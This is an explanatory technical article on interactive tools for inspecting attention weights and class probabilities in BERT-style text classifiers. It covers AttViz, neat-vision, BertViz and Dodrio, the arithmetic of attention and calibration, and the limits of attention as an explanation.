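# Interactive tools for inspecting attention and class probabilities in transformer text classifiers

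## How a transformer classifier produces attention weights and class probabilities

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "negative", "neutral" or "positive" for a film review. Many text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that use a calculation called attention to update their representation of each word by taking a weighted average over the whole text. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1, and anyone who runs the model can print them. Since 2017 researchers have built interactive tools that display these weights, some of them beside the classifier's probability for each class, for people who want to know which words a prediction depends on. Researchers disagree about how much the weights reveal about this, and much of the disagreement comes from details of the arithmetic.

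The usual example of a transformer classifier is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. BERT is old by the standards of the field, but classifiers of its type are still in use. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, found that fine-tuned BERT-style models beat classifiers based on large language models at assigning news topics and medical codes. On emotion classification, the gap may be smaller. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, found that the best systems that had seen no labelled data scored about one point lower on average than an encoder (a BERT-style model) fine-tuned on the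 target dataset, though their test sets could not rule out a gap of four or five points. Some of those systems are closed services that return only a probability for each option, so a tool cannot display their attention weights.

### One review, ten tokens

BERT processes text as subword tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 30,000. A program called a tokeniser keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, marking each piece after the first with two hash signs. For illustration, "boring" in the review "The plot was boring but short." could become "bor" and "##ing", though a real tokeniser may well keep such an ordinary word whole. The tokeniser also adds a special classification token (CLS) at the start and a separator token (SEP) at the end. With this split, and counting the full stop, the review has ten tokens.

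Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two sizes that Devlin and colleagues mainly reported. The vector is the sum of three learned parts, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two input sentences it belongs to (a lone review counts as the first). The classification token doesn't represent a word, and its vector starts out identical for every text. Any information about this review in its final vector therefore came from the other positions through attention, which is a decent reason to inspect attention.

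### What one head computes

BERT-base passes the ten vectors through 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. A head uses three learned matrices to make three shorter vectors from each position's vector: a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, divides each result by the square root of 64, and turns the ten results into ten weights with a function called softmax. It then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the products. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote this as

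$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Dividing by the square root beforehand keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over 64 of them would have a variance of 64 and a standard deviation of 8. When scores are that spread out, softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made the gradients used in training extremely small.

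The weights of one head form its attention matrix, here a grid of ten rows by ten columns. Each row belongs to the token that draws information, and each column to the token it draws from. The diagonal holds the weight each token gives to itself. The row of the classification token, called the classification row, shows how much that token draws from each token. Each row adds up to 1, but a column can add up to more or less. For example, if all ten tokens give the separator a weight of 0.6, its column adds up to 6. In BERT, a token can draw from tokens to its left and right, whereas in GPT-family models it can draw only from itself and earlier tokens, so almost half of the grid is zero.

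For each position, the layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by another learned matrix. It adds the result to the position's previous vector (a residual connection) and rescales the sum. A feed-forward network, two linear steps with a nonlinear function between them, then transforms each position separately, and the layer applies another residual connection and rescales again. The ten new vectors go on to the next layer.

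### From the classification token to a probability

After layer 12, the classifier keeps only the classification token's vector, *C*, and discards the other nine. Fine-tuning adds a matrix *W* with one row of 768 numbers for each class, and a class's score is the dot product of *C* with its row. Devlin and colleagues write the class probabilities as softmax($CW^T$). For three classes, *W* adds 2,304 numbers to the 110 million already in BERT-base, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them.

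Suppose the review scores 2.0 for "negative", 1.0 for "neutral" and −1.0 for "positive". Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which total 10.48. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (they add up to 1 before rounding). The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. When several labels can apply to one text, classifiers typically pass each label's score through its own function, as Henning and colleagues describe, and the probabilities need not add up to 1.

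The 0.71 may not be the actual chance that "negative" is correct. Softmax only rescales the scores, and training can keep pushing them apart after the classifier gets its training examples right, which raises the predicted probabilities without a matching gain in accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this mechanism and defines a classifier as calibrated if 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between probability and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

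The gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy depends on where the text comes from. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and measured calibration errors of 2.5 to 2.7 points on test data similar to the training data. On data from other sources, the errors were 7.0, 8.5 and 12.6 points. Later papers interpret this result in opposite ways, and the original numbers partly support both. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites it as evidence of good calibration, while Henning and colleagues list it among the studies that show BERT-style models to be poorly calibrated. More training data does not always reduce the gap. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the training data and by 6.6 points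 with all of it, even though the training procedure included a recalibration step.

That step, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the review's scores become 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, and its probabilities become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The predicted class stays the same, as Piccolo and colleagues note of the method in general. The attention weights also stay the same, because the classifier computed them earlier. The same attention display for this review could therefore appear beside a probability of either 0.71 or 0.55, depending on the temperature.

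### How many weights there are

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention matrices for each text, and the number of weights in each matrix is the square of the number of tokens. The ten-token review therefore produces 14,400 weights, a paragraph of 128 tokens about 2.4 million, and a text of 512 tokens about 37.7 million. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, which Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts as 384 separate attention structures for each input. No screen can legibly show all these weights, so every tool has to select, average, or summarize them, and two tools can give different pictures of the same prediction even if neither has a bug.

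### What the weights leave out

The attention weights are the same whichever class a person asks about, because the classes enter the calculation only through the matrix *W*, after the last layer. Asking "why negative?" and then "why not positive?" means looking at a different row of *W*. Fine-tuning adapts the attention weights to the task as a whole, so they may well be higher on words that help tell the classes apart, but they cannot show which class a word favours. The same holds for images. *TransCAM* (2022), a paper on locating objects in pictures, describes the classification token's averaged attention as class-agnostic, meaning that it mostly highlights foreground objects without distinguishing one target class from another.

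An attention weight also doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a class. Softmax outputs are positive, so even a strongly negative query-key product becomes a small positive weight. In a classifier with one layer, one head and no other parts, each token adds to a class's score its weight times the dot product of its transformed value vector with that class's row of *W*. If "bor" and "short" both have a weight of 0.3 in the classification row, and their dot products with the "negative" row are 4 and −2, then "bor" adds 1.2 to the score for "negative" and "short" subtracts 0.6, yet a display of attention weights would shade the two alike. Real classifiers have more layers in between, which makes the direction harder to work out, and the weights still don't show it. Some tools therefore also show saliency scores, which estimate how much a token affects the score of a chosen class.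 These are computed from gradients (how fast the score would change with small changes to the token's vector) or from changes to the input.

Most of the attention weights in the last layer have no effect on the class probabilities. A classifier like BERT's reads only the final vector of the classification token, so only that token's row in each layer 12 matrix can affect the output. The other nine rows build the final vectors of the other nine positions, which the classifier discards. For the ten-token review, this means that 1,080 of the layer's 1,200 weights could take any value without changing any probability. The same is not true of lower layers, because the classification row of layer 12 can draw on every position's vector from layer 11, and each of those vectors depends on its own row there. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) therefore starts from the classification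 token alone at layer 12 and works backwards. A classifier that averaged the final vectors of all positions would use every row.

A token's contribution to a head's output also depends on its value vector, which is multiplied by the attention weight and can vary in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. To test how much this matters in practice, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and measured the length of each value vector after applying the head's share of the output matrix. Lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, but in one head of layer 2 they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

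Separator tokens, which draw very large weights in BERT, tended to have short vectors where their weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so they contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, but their weights were almost unrelated to frequency. BERT seems to reduce the contribution of words like "the" through the length of their vectors, which a display of weights cannot show. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, so the exact figures may not carry over to a classifier, but a classifier multiplies weights by vectors in the same way.

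Some of the information that reaches the output bypasses the attention weights in the displayed layer. The residual connection carries each position's old vector forward regardless of the weights, and the feed-forward network then changes each vector without using them. These effects accumulate over the layers. By layer 11, the vector at the position of "bor" already contains information from "plot", "but" and the other tokens, so a large weight on that position in layer 12 applies to the mixture, and interpreting it as a weight on the word requires an extra assumption.

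### What a user wants to know

Someone who sees "negative, 0.71" above a row of shaded words usually wants to know which of those words would have changed the 0.71 if they had been different. DeRose and colleagues describe this as understanding how attention "informs classification". Vig, who also built one of the tools, cautioned in 2019 that attention might have limited value for explaining individual predictions, and experiments since then have tried to settle the question.

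Those experiments rely on the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary tool that shades random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking shading and distrust the others, and they make better decisions even though the shading has nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

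A shaded "boring" in the film review would look right to almost anyone, even if the classifier had relied on "short". Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They also doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and somebody can always find an input where the two differ. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a single input, and ask whether that is enough for the intended use.

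## AttViz: each token's attention to itself, with the class probabilities

AttViz is a browser tool that displays a classifier's attention weights beneath the probability it assigns to each class. Researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute, the University of Ljubljana and the University of Edinburgh built it as part of EMBEDDIA, an EU-funded research project. *AttViz* (Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues, 2020) presented the browser tool, and *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021) added a Python library for analysing whole datasets.

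Any such tool has to reduce the number of weights it displays. AttViz shows only the diagonal of each attention matrix, which holds the weight each token gives to itself. For a text of 512 tokens, the 12 heads of one layer produce about 3.1 million weights, of which only 6,144 are on the diagonal. Each diagonal weight belongs to a single token, so AttViz can display the values alongside the text without drawing lines between pairs of words. Škrlj and colleagues call these values "self-attention", but most researchers use that name for the whole mechanism, so "diagonal attention" is clearer.

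Both versions give little support for using the diagonal. In 2020 Škrlj and colleagues wrote that a token's weight on itself "potentially offers some insight" into its importance, and they pointed to similar findings on tabular data. The 2021 version drops "potentially", but neither version tests the claim. The appendix of *Feature Importance Estimation with Self-Attention Networks* (2020), which EMBEDDIA also funded, considers a similar idea, reading each input feature's importance from the main diagonal of a matrix of learned weights. That matrix covers a fixed set of features, whereas BERT computes new attention matrices for every text, so the idea doesn't necessarily apply there.

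### From a trained classifier to the screen

Before using AttViz, the user runs Python scripts that feed the texts through a trained model and save the predictions and attention values in a JSON file, because AttViz does not run the classifier itself. The instructions in the project's code repository, EMBEDDIA's *AttViz*, use an example in which BERT-base is fine-tuned to sort comments into four levels of hate speech. The script then loads the fine-tuned model, set to return its attention weights, classifies a test file, and saves the results. For a quick trial, the script can be set to process only every tenth text.

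The user uploads the file to the AttViz page, and the browser draws the visualisations locally. Škrlj and colleagues say that the public server does not anonymise texts, and they suggest a private installation for sensitive ones. They also warn that files with several million texts may exhaust the browser's memory, and suggest filtering the texts first, for instance to those the classifier got wrong. The file holds only stored results, so to see what would happen without a certain word, the user has to edit the text, run the scripts again and upload a new file.

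A horizontal bar at the top of the screen shows the class probabilities, with one colour per class, and a "Details" section below its legend gives the full distribution. According to the 2020 version, the bar lets people see which other classes the classifier rated as likely. The tokens appear below the bar in lower case, with a row of coloured cells for each head aligned beneath them. The film review from the previous section ("The plot was boring but short.") would take up 12 rows of ten cells each, or eight each if the export left out the two special tokens. A panel on the left lists the heads by number. The user can give each head its own colour and select one head to shade the text according to its values.

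AttViz can also plot the same values as a series. The tokens run from left to right, and each has a column of dots above it, one for each head. The highest and lowest dots are red, the rest are grey, and a line follows the mean. When the user hovers over part of the chart, AttViz highlights the matching words in the text. A tall column means that one or two heads give a token a large weight on itself while the rest do not, which is easy to miss in a grid of 12 rows.

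### neat-vision, the closest earlier tool

Škrlj and colleagues name neat-vision as the tool closest to theirs. Like AttViz, it shades the words of a text by attention and shows the class probabilities. According to its documentation (reproduced in the open source software index Ecosyste.ms as *NeAt-Vision*), it takes a JSON file with each text's tokens, true label, predicted label and one attention weight per token. Class probabilities are optional, and the user may instead supply raw scores, which neat-vision converts to probabilities. It can also display classifiers that give a text several labels and models that predict a number, and it exports its pictures as vector graphics for use in papers.

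neat-vision takes one weight per token, which suits older classifiers that pool the words of a sentence in a single attention step at the end. Its sample files come from a team's entries to SemEval 2018, a set of shared language tasks held before BERT's release. A transformer produces 144 attention matrices for each text, and neat-vision doesn't help reduce them to one list of weights. The user has to choose between the classification row of one head, an average over heads or something else.

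AttViz's scripts always take the diagonal of the attention matrix, which is each token's attention to itself. Having the scripts make this choice is more convenient, but it also makes the choice easier to overlook. The scripts read models from the PyTorch-Transformers library directly, and the browser shows each attention head separately until the user asks for a summary. According to a comparison table in both versions of the paper, only AttViz has an aggregated view, and AttViz and neat-vision show class probabilities but Vig's BertViz doesn't. The table also lists attention between different tokens as something BertViz shows and AttViz doesn't.

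### Reducing twelve values to one

The aggregated view summarises each token's values across the heads. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that token $j$ gives itself in head $i$, and let $h$ be the number of heads. The 2020 and 2021 versions both define five summaries and differ only on entropy. The 2020 formula uses $P_{ij}$, the probability of observing the value $A_{ij}$ among the token's values, while the 2021 formula uses $A_{ij}$ itself. In both, $m_j$ is the number of distinct values the token has.

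The table applies each formula to three invented tokens in a model with 12 heads. The first has a weight of 0.65 in one head and about 0.05 in the other eleven. The second has about 0.10 in every head, and the third about 0.90 in every head. No two of a token's 12 weights are exactly equal, as is nearly always the case with real weights.

| Summary | Formula | One strong head | All near 0.10 | All near 0.90 |
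|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{h}\sum_i A_{ij}$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{h-1}\sum_i (A_{ij}-\bar{A}_j)^2}$ | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximum | $\max_i A_{ij}$ | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | $\min_i A_{ij}$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Entropy (2020) | $-\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_i P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$ | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Entropy (2021) | $-\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_i A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$ | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

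The first two tokens have the same mean, but their maximum and standard deviation differ because one head stands out on the first token and none does on the second. Neither entropy formula is much use here. With 12 different values, every $P_{ij}$ is 1/12, so the 2020 formula gives every token the same result unless rounding makes some values equal. The 2021 formula gives different results, but they depend on how large the heads' weights are as well as how even they are. The heads have nearly equal values on the second and third tokens, yet these tokens get the highest and the lowest score, with the uneven first token in between.

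The 2021 formula also has a problem with $m_j$, the number of different values. If all 12 weights of the second token were 0.10, $m_j$ would fall from 12 to 1 and the formula would give 2.76 instead of 0.23. Ordinary entropy requires numbers that add up to 1, and a token's diagonal weights don't, because each comes from a different head's softmax. Dividing them by their total first would fix that. The 2021 version still defines $P_{ij}$ in its text although its formula no longer uses it, so at least one of the two formulas may be a mistake. AttViz users can rely on the mean, maximum and standard deviation, but are better off ignoring the entropy.

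### A news item between business and politics

The main example in both versions uses 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. Škrlj and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for three passes through a random 60% of them and set aside 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The classifier reached 96% accuracy on whole articles, but the texts on the screen are short segments, and neither version gives the accuracy on those.

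One segment, from a business article, is about homes and spending in the UK. The classifier chose business, but the bar shows a similar probability for politics. The tokens "trillion", "uk" and "total" have high diagonal values in some heads, and Škrlj and colleagues link the choice of business to "trillion" and "uk". They consider politics a more sensible second choice than sport, and conclude that seeing attention and output together makes the classifier easier to interpret.

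The bar shows that the classifier nearly chose politics, which the predicted label alone would hide. The attention values don't explain why it was close, since they are the same whichever class the user asks about. "Trillion" could favour business and "uk" politics, or both could favour business while some less prominent word favoured politics. The first is quite plausible, because in another segment, which the classifier assigned to politics, the aggregated view emphasises "development", "poorer" and, again, "uk". But a word that stands out in both a business text and a politics text explains little about the choice between them. Deleting "uk" from the business segment and classifying it again would have helped to settle the word's role, but neither version reports such a test.

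The two versions also differ on which word head 5 emphasises in the politics segment: "servants" (from "civil servants") in the 2020 text and "development" in the 2021 text. Both seem reasonable for an article about politics, but a person who already knows the predicted class can usually find a highlighted word that suits it, which is part of the problem with this kind of reading. Neither version includes a user study, so the evidence that AttViz helps people consists of examples that its developers selected and interpreted.

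### Signs that the diagonal misses something

Škrlj and colleagues report several observations that fit poorly with the idea that diagonal attention marks the important words. One is that only a few heads had high values for individual tokens. They suggest that the other heads may deal with relations between tokens. The arithmetic at least partly supports this, since a token that gives itself a weight of 0.02 gives the other 0.98 to other tokens. For most heads, then, the display leaves out nearly all of a token's attention.

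In most of the texts they examined, the first token also had a high value. The 2021 version doesn't mention this pattern, but the 2020 version offers two possible reasons for it. The first is that pretraining teaches BERT to predict the next token, which might make the opening token especially relevant. This explanation doesn't fit BERT well, because BERT learned to fill in missing words. The second is that an opening word with a lot of meaning may really matter to the topic. That could be true of some news items, but it would be odd for most, since many English sentences open with words like "the". BERT also tends to put large weights on its special tokens whatever the text is about. If the exported file includes the classification token, the emphasised first token may be that token rather than a word.

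Škrlj and colleagues found a similar problem across whole datasets using the offline library, which reads the same JSON files as the browser tool and so works with the same diagonal values. For each dataset, they ranked tokens by mean attention and plotted the top 35, with each token's highest value shown behind its mean. Besides the BBC news, they used a dataset of insults in social media comments and a hate-speech dataset. Swear words and similar terms did not dominate the rankings for either, and the tokens with the highest attention were often not key words or words with much meaning. Even tokens far down the list had high maximum values in some texts, so a token's average is a poor guide to its value in a particular text.

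They take this as a sign that attention picks up interactions between tokens even where single words could have been enough. That may be true, but the rankings would look much the same if a token's attention to itself had little to do with its importance, and the data don't separate the two explanations. Either way, the result fits poorly with the tool's recommended use. Both versions recommend AttViz above all for tasks such as detecting hate speech, on the grounds that individual tokens carry the key information there, but hate speech is one of the two tasks where the most attended tokens were not the obvious ones.

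The library also draws a word cloud for each head, showing which tokens the head weights most heavily across a dataset, and compares heads with a measure called FUJI integrals. Both may help a user judge whether two heads have the same function. They don't add evidence about which words a prediction depends on, because they too are computed from each token's attention to itself.

### What a weight on oneself measures

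Suppose a head gives "trillion" a weight of 0.9 on itself. In the head's update for that token, the token's own value vector gets 90% of the weight, and the other tokens' value vectors share the remaining 10%. The weight therefore measures how little context the head brings in for "trillion". It doesn't measure how much other tokens attend to "trillion", which depends on the other entries in its column of the attention matrix.

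A token's attention to itself and the total attention it receives can rank tokens in opposite orders. For example, in one head on the ten-token film review, "bor" might give itself 0.9 and receive 0.01 from each of the other nine tokens, while "plot" gives itself 0.05 and receives 0.05 from "bor" and 0.3 from each of the other eight. The diagonal value for "bor" is then 18 times that for "plot", but the column sums are 0.99 for "bor" and 2.5 for "plot".

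Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, used column sums to decide which tokens a classifier could do without. At each layer they added up the weights in each token's column over all heads, kept the vectors with the highest totals and dropped the rest. This made BERT up to 4.5 times faster with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy. To check the score on film reviews, they removed one token at a time at a given layer and measured how well the new predictions agreed with the original ones. The higher the token's score, the more the agreement fell. Column sums still have faults, since the separator can get an enormous total even though its value vectors are often short. Diagonal attention would need the same kind of token-removal check, but neither paper on AttViz contains one.

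Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested the diagonal more directly in *SparseBERT*. They pretrained BERT-base with an extra learned number between 0 and 1 for each position in the attention matrix. A low number adds a large penalty to the score at that position before the softmax, which pushes its weight towards zero, so the learned numbers show which positions the model can most easily lose. Each of the 12 heads had its own set of numbers, shared by all the layers. Averaged over the heads, the diagonal was the least important part of the matrix. Positions next to it were the most important, and the special tokens also ranked high.

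Shi and colleagues then trained a BERT-base without the diagonal, so that no token could attend to itself, and fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks. It averaged 83.9 on the development data and 80.3 on the test data, against 83.8 and 79.7 for their ordinary BERT-base. A third model, which lost randomly chosen positions instead, scored slightly lower than both, with 83.4 on the development data and 79.4 on the test data. On film-review sentiment, the task most like the examples here, the model without the diagonal did better than the ordinary one on the development data (93.8 against 92.9) and equally well on the test data (93.4).

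They suspect that this is because the residual connection preserves a token's own information even when its attention weight on itself is zero. A low diagonal value in AttViz therefore doesn't mean that the classifier has lost the word's information. However, the experiment shows only that a model can learn to work without diagonal weights. A classifier trained with them may still rely on them.

One result in *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) seems to contradict this, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of a token's weight on itself. Removing all the "diagonal" heads from BERT-large, without further training, left it unable to answer questions about a passage, while removing the "vertical" heads did much less damage. In that paper, "diagonal" is the name of a type of head. Such heads may put much of their weight on neighbouring tokens, which Shi and colleagues found to be the most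 important positions, and the experiment removed everything those heads do.

### Which layer the values come from

How much a diagonal value can matter also depends on its layer, and neither version of the paper states which layer the scripts export. The example in EMBEDDIA's instructions sets the number of attention heads to 12. BERT-base has 144 heads in total, so 12 could fit either a single layer or an average over the layers. The instructions also don't specify whether the file includes the classification and separator tokens. Škrlj and colleagues speculate that the emphasised first token could be a meaningful word, which is weak evidence that they saw words in that position.

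If the values come from the last layer, almost none of them can affect the class probabilities, because only the classification token's row of attention weights counts there. The only diagonal value in that row is the token's attention to itself. For the ten-token review, this leaves 12 of the layer's 120 diagonal values, one for each head, and all 12 belong to a token that isn't a word. If the export also removes the special tokens, none of the attention values on the screen can affect the prediction.

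Even the 12 values that count don't show which words the classification token attends to. If its attention to itself is 0.7 in some head, its attention to the other nine tokens totals 0.3. That 0.3 could be almost entirely on "bor" or spread evenly over the whole review, and the diagonal would look the same.

The other diagonal values in the last layer could still correlate with importance, even though they don't affect the prediction, because the head uses the same learned matrices for every row. Goyal and colleagues found that the vectors in BERT grow more alike from layer to layer. When they made the prediction from another position's final vector instead of the classification token's, accuracy on film reviews fell by only 1.2% on average, from 92.43%. But this similarity also makes the on-screen label "trillion" misleading, since a high value there describes a mixture of the whole segment.

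An average over all 12 layers would combine 11 layers in which the words' diagonal values can affect the output with one in which they can't. Anyone who uses AttViz on their own classifier should therefore check which layer the export script reads before interpreting the colours. They may also have to maintain the code themselves, since the repository was last changed in October 2023 and had 13 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' April 2025 index entry, *AttViz*.

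It might be worth changing the script slightly to export the last layer's classification row instead of the diagonal. This row also has one value per token for each head, so the browser could display it in the same way. All of these weights feed into the prediction, although they still wouldn't show which class a word favours.

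## BertViz and Dodrio: finding relevant heads among many

AttViz keeps its display small by leaving out every weight between two different tokens. BertViz, which Vig presented in 2019, shows them all, so the user has to find the useful ones among the 144 attention matrices of a model like BERT-base. Dodrio, a later tool from Georgia Tech, scores the heads to help the user choose which to inspect. BertViz shows no prediction and Dodrio shows only a predicted label, so neither replaces AttViz's bar of class probabilities. Dodrio's default importance score can also give a high rank to a head that does almost nothing.

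### Three views of the weights

BertViz runs in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output. Its head view shows the tokens in two columns, with those receiving information on the left and those supplying it on the right. A line joins each pair, and it is thicker for larger attention weights and coloured by head. The user picks a layer and one or more of its heads, and can select a single token to see only that token's lines. For two-sentence inputs, a filter keeps only the lines that run from one sentence to the other.

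The model view shows all the heads as a grid of thumbnails, with one row per layer and one column per head. Clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it. Vig and Belinkov (2019) explain some of the shapes in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. Horizontal stripes mean that tokens attend to themselves, a triangle means that they attend to the first token, and a few sharp lines suggest links between particular words. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, where a classifier decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. Heads that link the two sentences produce a cross-hatched thumbnail, which is easy to spot in the grid. The thumbnails come from BERT before fine-tuning, so they show heads that a paraphrase classifier might use, but Vig did not check whether one does.

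For a selected token, the neuron view shows the steps in calculating its attention weights: the token's query, the key of every other token, the products of their matching entries, the sum of those products, and the weight after the softmax. BERT-base divides each sum by 8 before the softmax, so raising one token's sum by 8 multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens by about 2.7.

Vig used this view on a GPT-2 head whose weights shrink with distance. The queries were nearly identical for every token except the first, so the weights depended little on the text, and a few entries seemed to produce most of the decline. The view shows how a weight is computed, but it omits the value vectors and later layers, which a user needs to see how the weight affects a class score. In 2019 Vig planned to add value vectors, but the documentation for version 1.4.1, on PyPI's *BertViz* page, still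 describes the same three views. The neuron view works only with the modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa that come with the tool.

### Looking up the classification token

To see which tokens the classification token attends to in the review "The plot was boring but short," a user loads their fine-tuned model with attention output enabled, runs the review through it and opens BertViz's head view. They choose the last layer, which is numbered 11 because BertViz counts from zero, and select the classification token on the left. The remaining lines show that token's attention weights in each of the 12 heads, which are the only weights in that layer that can affect the prediction. AttViz can't show these weights, except for the one the classification token gives itself.

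The result may still be hard to use. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base before fine-tuning and measured how widely each head spread its attention. In the last layer, the classification token's attention had an average entropy of 3.89, about as spread out as an even split over 49 tokens. A display of that attention would show many faint lines. Fine-tuning may concentrate the attention on fewer tokens, but a user may still not see one thick line from the classification token to "bor".

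BertViz's head and model views can't show the class probabilities a user wants to explain, because they take only the attention weights and the tokens as input. The documentation's sample code also loads the model without the matrix *W* that turns the classification token's vector into class scores, so anyone who copies it never computes a prediction. A user can load the complete classifier and print the probabilities elsewhere in the notebook, but has to match them to the pictures by hand. Without the probabilities, the user can't tell a confident "negative" from a near tie, or a correct prediction from a mistake. If they replace "boring" with "gripping" and redraw the lines, they will see which weights changed but not whether the predicted class did.

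In one of Vig's examples, GPT-2 continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question" differently depending on whether the next word was "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". This pattern suggests gender bias largely because Vig also printed the two continuations. The example doesn't establish that this head caused the difference, since Vig did not change or remove the head.

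Vig's 2019 paper cautions only in passing about explaining individual predictions, but the current documentation gives this caution its own heading. It warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain a prediction directly, and refers readers interested in how the input affects the output to saliency methods in two other tools, the Language Interpretability Toolkit and Ecco.

### How Dodrio scores the heads

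Wang, Turko and Chau (2021) built Dodrio to make the search for relevant heads less haphazard. The browser tool opens with a grid of circles, one for each head in a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Each circle's colour and size summarise three scores.

The semantic score compares two lists of numbers with one entry per token. One list holds the total attention that each token receives in the head (the column sums of the attention matrix), and the other holds each token's sentiment score. If the dataset has no sentiment scores, Dodrio uses saliency scores instead. With $a$ for the attention received and $s$ for the sentiment or saliency, the semantic score is their cosine similarity:

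$$m=\frac{\sum_j a_j s_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2}}$$

The syntactic score, $n$, measures how well a head predicts grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its object. Dodrio treats the token that each word attends to most as the head's prediction, and computes how often this prediction is correct for each type of link. The score is the head's highest accuracy on any one type. By default, the importance score, $c$, is the head's maximum attention weight, averaged over the dataset.

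The hue of the circle depends on $m-n$ and runs from blue for syntactic heads through purple to red for semantic ones. The shade depends on the larger of $m$ and $n$, with darker circles for higher scores, and the size depends on $c$. A large dark red circle therefore marks a head with concentrated attention that goes mostly to words with strong sentiment. Purple can mean that a head scores well on both measures or badly on both, so the user also has to check the shade.

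Clicking on a circle opens a graph of that head's attention on the chosen sentence. The nodes are tokens, shaded by saliency, and the arrows between them are attention weights. The user can raise a threshold to hide weaker arrows. Another view shows the links that a head predicts beside the sentence's actual grammatical links.

Dodrio's syntactic score uses raw accuracy. A head can therefore score well just by attending to the neighbouring word, because many grammatical links are between adjacent words. Clark and colleagues had earlier accounted for this by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. BERT's best head for direct objects was right 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the rule. For particles, such as "up" in "give up", the best head reached 99.1%, but always picking the previous word gave 91.4%. In Dodrio, a head that only attends to the previous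 word could get a darker blue than the direct-object head.

### "It" and "film"

Wang and colleagues demonstrate Dodrio on a review sentence saying that a coming-of-age film avoids the clichés and mocking humour of its genre "as it provides a fresh view of an old type". A reader can tell that "it" means the film and not the genre, because the sentence praises the film and criticises the genre. They picked head 7 in layer 1 from the overview because its colour marked it as semantic, and found that "it" attends strongly to "film" in that head. They take this as confirmation that the model resolves the pronoun as a reader does.

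Some BERT heads seem to link pronouns to the right nouns. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the best head picked the correct earlier mention for 64% of pronouns, compared with 29% for a rule that picks the nearest mention and 70% for a more elaborate set of rules. But a single sentence is weak evidence that head 7 does this regularly. The head's colour adds little evidence, because the semantic score uses only the total attention each token receives and would be the same whether "film" received its attention from "it" or from "genre".

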